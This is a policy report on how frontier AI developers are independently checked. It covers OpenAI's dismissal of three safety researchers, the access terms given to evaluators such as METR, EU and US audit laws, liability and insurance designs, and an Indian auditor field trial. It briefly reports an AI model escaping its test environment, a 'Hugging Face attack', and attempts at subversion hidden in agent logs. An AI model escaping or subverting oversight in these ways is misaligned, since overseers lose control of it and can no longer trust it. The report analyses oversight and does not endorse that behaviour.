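OpenAI's staff had recent reasons to be careful about what they told outsiders. On 8 October, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that the company had fired them the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

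Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and said the grounds for the firing were a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers told OpenAI's oversight bodies in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

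OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It did not say what the breach was.

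Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers say they never received any. Either way, other employees have seen colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lose their jobs over the handling of information, and a cautious employee could conclude that it is safer to tell evaluators less. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later, so it did not end the relationship.

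### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had already set out five conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It had more than 100 signatories at publication and more than 200 by mid-October. The ratings below are judgements based on the reported terms.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four agreements |
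|---|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, no payment that depends on findings | Met, on the reported terms | Partly met: Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its team; Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, across a range of risks | Partly met: only METR has deep access | Partly met: four evaluators, all working on alignment and safeguards |
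| Openness about methods, findings and terms; direct contact with the board; narrow, time-limited redaction | Partly met: redaction is narrow, but contact with the board is not reported | Partly met: evaluators can describe some of their limits and Transluce can reach a board committee, but redaction is broad |
| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Not reported | Not reported |
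| Access equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks, except to customers' and other third parties' data | Partly met, but close: legal material and model architecture are also off limits | Unmet |

The Forum cites AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into defined terms. Apollo's four months far exceed the standard's guideline of 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks, which include the winter holidays, exceed it by less. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions against the standard in its final report, which will make it easier to judge how fully they meet its other terms.

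Several signatories of the letter work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms. One was Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, who signed in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement with OpenAI, under which it described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. This suggests OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position. An evaluator that insists on all five conditions may get no access, while the developer can approach a less demanding evaluator.

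The conditions would protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't mention employees who talk to evaluators. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this looks like a serious omission.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, she said, because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary agreements but agreed with the critics. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

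OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description may well be accurate. Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run are valuable evidence that few outsiders have seen. Comparing OpenAI's pilots only with Anthropic's top tier is also a little unfair, since Anthropic gives SecureBio far less than it gives METR. But Altman promised access measured against what OpenAI's own employees can see, which the company can determine without an industry standard. Anthropic had provided something close to that access a month earlier. OpenAI had also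 worked with METR long enough that unfamiliarity cannot explain the narrower terms it gave METR.

Based on the published terms, OpenAI has probably satisfied the Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, but it has not kept Altman's promise. It still could. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out an assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

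### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection that applies to both companies. An evaluator can work inside a company with full access to its systems and still be unable to show that a safety claim is true.

The volume of material is part of the problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that most of their effort would go into keeping up with the documents. A rough calculation supports his point. Six people who each read 20 logs a day for four months, or about 85 working days, would read 10,200. If those logs were a random sample and showed no attempts at subversion, there could still be nearly 300 attempts among a million logs, at 95%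 confidence.

Evaluators can delegate the reading to AI models, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote afterwards that the models' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Even complete records are a limited guide to future behaviour, and giving evaluators more access would not solve that problem. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure tests reveal much beyond the settings in which evaluators run them.

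Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Evaluators would then know which records to request, and readers could see which claims remain unproven. One confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that there were none, even if the evaluators had read only a fraction of the logs. Access is therefore much better for disproving false claims than for proving true ones. It is also hard to replace with tests of a finished model, which Apollo argues could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

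### What holds the companies back

The terms suggest that developers have at least five separate concerns, although they usually cite trade secrets to explain the restrictions. A contract can address some of these concerns much better than others.

Contracts can do much to protect trade secrets. Anthropic put its model architecture off limits and opened most of the rest to evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which can make it harder for an evaluator to take what she learns to a competitor. METR has worked with both companies and got less access at OpenAI. Since the two companies are competitors and presumably have similar secrets to protect, concerns other than secrecy probably affect the terms as well.

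Evaluators can keep weaknesses in a company's defences from leaking by working on company devices, giving the details to the board and delaying publication while the company makes repairs. OpenAI's protocols include such delays. A delay does the public little harm if it has a fixed end and the evaluators can check the repairs.

Staff time gets less attention. Employees have to find records, approve interviews and write attestations, and in August OpenAI at first declined to collect a fuller set of records because of the extra time it would take. Narrow access can add to this work, since evaluators who cannot search a system themselves have to ask an employee to do it. Broader access increases the risk of leaks but may save staff some work. None of the reported terms guarantees evaluators any employee time.

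No company says that it restricts evaluators to avoid embarrassment. Apollo's ban on suppressing findings merely because they are unfavourable addresses that motive, but METR's right to criticise redactions at Anthropic does so more effectively because METR doesn't have to prove the motive. Neither term prevents a company from offering a critical evaluator less access next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A longer contract or funding from a source other than the developer would help, but an evaluator with both would still need the company's permission to return.

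Private terms can do least about legal exposure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced the agreements, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a suit has reason to worry about what evaluators write down, including in the full reports that only its board will see. Anthropic's contract can keep its lawyers' advice from METR, but no contract between a developer and an evaluator can stop a court from ordering either to hand over a report. Nor can it guarantee that a regulator will treat a company more leniently for inviting the evaluator in.

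## Laws and bills that require or reward independent checks

Unlike a contract between a developer and an evaluator, a law can reach developers that would never have signed a contract, and it can limit what courts do with the results. By early December 2026, the EU and several American states had adopted rules on AI safety or on those who check it, and a stricter bill was before Congress. Only one state law requires audits of frontier developers, and those audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own rules. The EU's code calls for outside testing of the models, with exceptions. Only the bill in Congress would have outsiders judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

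| Law or bill | Who it covers | What outsiders check | Who chooses and pays them | What the public sees | Start and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The model's risks, with two exceptions | The developer | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the EU's AI Office | Since August 2025; since August 2026, fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
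| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the law, every year | The developer | A high-level summary | Audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | No audit required | Not applicable | The developer's own framework | January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
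| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | AI auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company wants an audit | The company | Details of registered auditors | Ban on unregistered audits from 2029; removal from the register |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), "large" developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework, every year | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | A year after enactment; up to $1 million per violation per day |
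| FRONTIER Act (bill), "very large" developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether safeguards are adequate, at least twice a year | The developer, from licensed bodies | A summary and a redacted report | A year after the government licenses the first body able to take the work; up to $1 million per violation per day |

Wherever the table has an outside checker, the developer chooses and pays it.

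### The EU code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

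A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. One is that the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. The other is that the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

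Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since nobody gains from repeating a test on a nearly identical model or from requiring a test that no evaluator is available to do. But the developer initially decides whether two models are similar. The second exception matters most while evaluators are scarce, and a developer that offers them poor terms is more likely to find none.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

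These signatures do not reliably predict which companies give outside evaluators access. xAI accepted the one chapter that calls for outside evaluation, yet METR's public list has no assessment of an xAI model. Meta rejected the code, then gave METR access to its internal models early in 2026. Meta may have objected more to being bound by the code than to outside evaluation itself.

### Illinois and New York

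The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it has since become law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on a California bill, describes the Illinois law's terms. An auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor then writes and signs a report that covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. The Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report.

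OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, which shows that they will accept a compulsory audit, though a fairly mild one. The law requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Both companies also already had outsiders reviewing their work, and a law would make their rivals do something similar. That would ease the trust dilemma between developers.

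New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Researchers could therefore compare New York with Illinois from 2028, but the comparison would be weak because the largest developers operate in both states, and an audit done for Illinois covers the same company that operates in New York.

### How California came to regulate auditors first

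California's legislature has removed compulsory audits from AI bills several times. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the final law dropped this requirement. Bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care lost similar clauses. By July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection could find no enacted California law that required an independent audit of an AI system.

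The committee thought a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups might explain why. The groups wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures, professional rules or way to hold auditors accountable. They had a point, but their argument is also circular, because few people will train as AI auditors until someone is required to hire them.

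California's AB 1405 and SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate AI auditors before requiring any audits. The laws create two tiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks.

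Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state officials to publish the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by May 2027, well ahead of the original deadline. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on measures that went far beyond those laws: placing IVOs inside frontier developers, having them verify companies' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

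California did make independent child-safety audits compulsory for companion chatbots through SB 1119, signed on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The lack of an established auditing profession did not stop legislators when the harm was familiar and the victims were children. But voters, like customers, may demand little evidence about catastrophic risk.

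### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. For the largest developers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a repeating process:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses IVOs after reviewing their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry.
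2. Each very large developer hires an IVO and gives it the unredacted records, systems and access to staff that it reasonably needs. The work covers models the developer uses only internally.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time. It must describe any important limits on what it could see.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more to say whether that is enough. The government gets this opinion too.
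5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill's terms differ from those that evaluators have negotiated for themselves. A very large developer could not withdraw unannounced, as the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could. The government would also read the first version of the IVO's report.

The permitted reasons for redaction are still broad and include trade secrets and "risk-prevention mechanisms". But the developer must describe and justify each redaction, and federal or state law officers can challenge it. The Under Secretary can then read the original and decide. Under the OpenAI agreements, evaluators can at best tell the public that a redaction mattered. A law can instead give the decision to someone who has seen what the company removed and does not depend on the company for access.

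The bill does less to make developers act on a bad report. Its section on verification sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the IVO's recommendations, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the maximum penalty for defying such an order as $10 million per violation per day. A serious fault that poses no imminent catastrophic risk could therefore remain uncorrected while the developer and the IVO discuss it.

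The standard may also be too easy to meet. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million, so the model passes even if the developer could halve the risk for $1 million. The bill's definition does not require developers to take cheap precautions, and it allows benefits to some people to outweigh risks to others. Regulations could add stricter minimum requirements.

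Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but sees a gap in its coverage. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company with little to sell could spend far more than $10 billion without counting as very large. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would not even count as large and would need no audit at all. King would apply the duty to developers that pass either threshold. The bill also lets officials raise its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. King would let them lower it too, in case developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

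LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that Democrats will control the House from January. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so Trahan and the other sponsors would have to introduce the bill again.

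### Reading the developers' support

Anthropic's position has changed most clearly. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but thought nobody yet knew what standards to apply. In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a regulator, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let evaluators publish their own reviews with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. Anthropic also proposed seeking public or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on one client. METR later got similar publication rights in its contract with Anthropic.

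Amodei's essay came out a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain it. The main ideas of the FRONTIER Act also predate the breach, since the draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June already included licensed IVOs. However, one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited a model's escape from its test environment that week as a reason to act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

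There is little evidence that developers changed their minds after July. Lawyers writing in Mondaq saw the voluntary White House Accord as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. But its signatories allowed for later laws, so a developer could sign it and still want a statute.

A company's public support for a bill can also mislead, because its lobbyists may still ask for narrower definitions, or it may leave the opposition to a trade association. Industry groups opposed both California bills, and the California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. A bill's thresholds and deadlines can determine whether auditors find anything, but outsiders rarely see who asked for them.

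A developer may also support a federal bill because it would prevent stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is meant to block. The sponsors present a single national standard as a benefit to developers. An earlier draft limited state law further, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing those limits. According to King, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the June draft "net-negative as written" but the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

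Under pre-emption, the largest developers would exchange an Illinois audit of whether they follow their frameworks for a more frequent federal assessment of whether the frameworks work, so the present rules would not become weaker for them. For the middle tier, the federal audit closely follows the Illinois one, including the list of what the report must contain. Developers would gain protection from any new state demands, which could matter a lot after Newsom's September order. Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the California laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

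### Government inspection

Lawmakers can choose among three basic designs for independent checks. Under government inspection, the law sets a standard and gives officials the right to enter the developer's premises, see its systems and talk to its staff. The officials, or experts they appoint, decide whether the developer meets the standard, and can order changes or stop a release. The EU's AI Act includes part of this design. It lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints.

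The main weakness of the checks carried out so far is that evaluators depend on good relations with developers. Government inspectors avoid this problem because they do not need a developer's goodwill to be invited back. They can also use secret intelligence that no private firm may see.

The usual objection is that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do and cannot write rules fast enough to keep up. Governments can reduce this problem by hiring, but they would compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Developers may fear political misuse more. After the US government's erratic interventions in 2026, a company could reasonably worry that officials would use an inspection to favour a rival or punish a critic.

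The FRONTIER Act limits this danger in its emergency powers. The Secretary must give written reasons for an emergency order and say what would end it. A final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and the developer can challenge the order at a hearing and in court.

### Licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a risk below a certain level, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would choose their own methods and compete for clients. The government would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

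Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, has developed a voluntary version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which AI companies "opt in" in return for a trusted signal and greater legal clarity. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) reported that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers that the first version of the bill would have created.

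Private verifiers can pay for scarce expertise and change their tests as models change, without waiting for a new law. King expects them to attract engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. He also expects competition to keep their quality high, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent.

That reputation could also work against safety. A thorough verifier may well be slow, and a developer racing its competitors has a strong reason to prefer a quick one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so a verifier with high standards could lose business.

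Licensing might make this worse, because every licensed verifier's approval would meet the same legal duty. Unless outsiders could tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, a developer would gain nothing from choosing a strict one. The government would then have to ensure strictness through licensing alone. A regulator could instead assign verifiers to developers, or pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry. The FRONTIER Act does neither, although it bars financial conflicts of interest and requires funding disclosures and a yearly report on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

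The bill also limits lawsuits against IVOs. If a model that a licensed IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and only if they can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this limit, a small non-profit might refuse the work, since a single claim could exceed everything it owns. But the limit also means that a careless IVO would risk losing its licence but would not have to pay victims.

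### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes using liability insurance to put the checker's own money at risk. Under such a system, the law makes a developer liable for certain harms and requires it to carry insurance up to a fixed amount. Before offering a policy, an insurer examines the developer or hires specialists to do so. The insurer charges more for greater risk, can require particular safeguards, and pays if the harm occurs. A developer cannot operate if no insurer will cover it.

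The developer still chooses and pays its checker, but the checker is now an insurer, and leniency costs it money. Suppose a careless insurer sells a $1 billion policy priced for a 1% yearly chance of a full claim, when the true chance is 3%. It expects to pay out $10 million a year but will pay $30 million on average. Insurers have had a similar role before, as when American fire insurers backed the testing body Underwriters Laboratories.

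Insurance works much less well for the largest harms. An insurer loses only what the policy covers, so it has little reason to care about damage above that amount. For example, a $100 million safeguard might lower the probability of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth $500 million to the public but only $10 million to an insurer with a $1 billion policy, so the insurer would not demand the safeguard. Raising the required cover would help, but above some amount no insurer could pay the claim. Insurers also base prices on past claims. With no record of AI catastrophes, they would have to guess, and competition for business may lead them to set prices too low.

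Compulsory insurance suits harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, such as many hacking losses. Inspectors or licensed verifiers with real power over releases look more promising for catastrophes that could bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. A law could combine the two approaches, for instance by requiring insurance for ordinary damage and inspection for the gravest risks.

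### What a safe harbour buys

A safe harbour rewards developers for passing an independent check but doesn't require one. Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer with the right certificate can use it in its defence, and how much weight it carries depends on the law.

SB 813 went through three versions of this reward. The first draft, from March 2025, gave a developer a complete defence to claims of injury or property damage if its model had a valid certificate at the time, except for intentional misconduct. A later version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the law that Newsom signed, an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Only the liability shield failed, although AI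 Frontiers describes SB 813 itself as having failed.

The Senate committee had objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members often represent injured people, opposed the 2025 version. The Chamber's opposition suggests that the offer of immunity was not enough to win over at least some businesses, perhaps because they feared that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice.

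A strong safe harbour can buy less checking than a moderate one. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it 30. A lenient certifier costs 5 and a strict one costs 12, including the repairs it demands. The developer's gain depends on how much each certificate saves it in court:

| Legal reward | Lenient certificate saves | Strict certificate saves | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
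| Full immunity with either | 30 (net gain 25) | 30 (net gain 18) | Lenient |
| Court weighs the quality of the check | 5 (net gain 0) | 20 (net gain 8) | Strict |
| Court gives any check little weight | 2 (net loss 3) | 8 (net loss 4) | Neither |

If a certificate gives full immunity, the developer has reason to get the certificate but not a rigorous check, because a court never examines how good the check was. Intermediate protection leads the developer to get a real check, while under the weakest protection it would rather face the lawsuits. A legislature can also keep full immunity and make lenient certificates rarer by licensing checkers strictly, or cancel the immunity if the developer hid something from the checker.

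California's final wording could lead to the outcome in either the second or the third row. Mondaq considers its meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A serious audit will be worth paying for if judges look closely at what the auditor examined, but if they treat all audits alike, developers will probably buy the cheapest or none. A victim's lawyers may also ask to see the report, and a developer that ignored its auditor's warnings could end up worse off than one that had no audit. Connecticut's 2026 AI law takes a similar approach in a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

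### What the early laws cannot yet show

No frontier developer has yet had to be audited under any of these American laws. The Illinois duty starts in 2028. The EU's duty is older, but the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the AI Act only since August 2026, and the code's exceptions allow a developer to comply without any outside evaluation. So far, the laws are evidence of what legislators could pass and what companies would say about it, but not that a compulsory check finds more than a voluntary one.

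Even after audits begin, OpenAI and Anthropic will be poor test cases for the effect of mandatory audits, because both had outside evaluators before any law required them. The effect will be easier to see at developers such as xAI and Nvidia, which have no METR assessment on record. If Illinois auditors report material deviations that these companies had not disclosed, the audit requirement will have produced information that a voluntary system did not. Clean summaries would be harder to interpret. They could mean that the companies follow their frameworks, that the frameworks require little, or that the auditors were lenient because they want to be hired again. Illinois publishes only summaries, so outsiders may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

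California will test the reward separately. Once the state has designated its first IVOs, a frontier developer that pays for an assessment it does not need will show that it values the legal protection, the good publicity or the information more than the cost. If none does, the most likely explanations will be that developers are too unsure how courts will treat audits or think they already have enough outside reviewers.

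## Experiments and surveys on auditors, disclosure and public demand

Critics expect auditors to go easy on companies that choose and pay them. Economists tested this prediction in India by comparing auditors that factories hired themselves with auditors that someone else assigned and paid.

### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submits no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

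The rules included safeguards much like those in California's new laws on AI auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants, auditors and the regulator all thought the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, and a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (about $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

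### The trial and its results

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed audit in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a real audit and a modest profit.
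3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

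Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. According to the repeat readings, only 41% did. Auditors favoured numbers between 75% and 100% of the limit, which showed that a plant complied without making it look remarkably clean:

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
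|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, from a central fund | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued.

The reform changed how the same audit firms reported, rather than attracting more honest auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems in 2009, and fifteen did in 2010. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, they found that the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system.

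About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants with reformed audits than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

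The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

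Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and do no more work if there were no repeat checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

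### What carries over to AI evaluators

The trial's lesson about conflicts of interest probably applies to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe auditors in every third-party market have poor incentives to tell the truth, because the audited firm hires them. Pooled funding alone would leave AI evaluators dependent on developers for access, so someone other than the developer would also need to assign them, as in Gujarat.

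The amount of false reporting in Gujarat is a poor guide to how much to expect in AI. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed on price to produce reports that the regulator barely read. The organisations that evaluate frontier AI are few and well known, and a fabricated result could ruin one of them. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history suggests this is not enough without a regulator's oversight. In AI, I expect softened wording and narrow questions to be more common than invented data.

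Randomly assigning evaluators would also be harder because they specialise. A group that tests for biological risks cannot simply replace one that studies covert misbehaviour. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is hard to learn about a client. Secrecy is a bigger concern too, because an AI agent's logs may reveal how its developer trained it, whereas a pollution reading reveals little about how a factory dyes its cloth. A developer could reasonably object to showing those logs to an evaluator it had no part in choosing.

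Repeat checks work well for pollution because two teams can take the same measurement at the same outlet. Two AI evaluators can run the same test or read the same logs, but they can't check an estimate of catastrophic risk by repeating a measurement. A regulator could therefore pay evaluators for accuracy only on the work that can be repeated.

One way around this is to create a case with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which proposes secretly changing something to see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant 20 fake attempts at subversion in a developer's logs and base part of the evaluator's pay on how many she finds. This would show whether she searches carefully, but not whether she would report a real attempt frankly if it embarrassed the developer.

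The largest difference from AI is that the law already required the Gujarat plants to have audits. The trial therefore shows how to make a compulsory audit more honest, but not how to persuade a company to accept a voluntary one. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, and others risked a penalty. The share of plants that submitted reports did not differ significantly between the two systems, so there is no sign that stricter auditors drove plants away. AI developers that can refuse without penalty may react differently.

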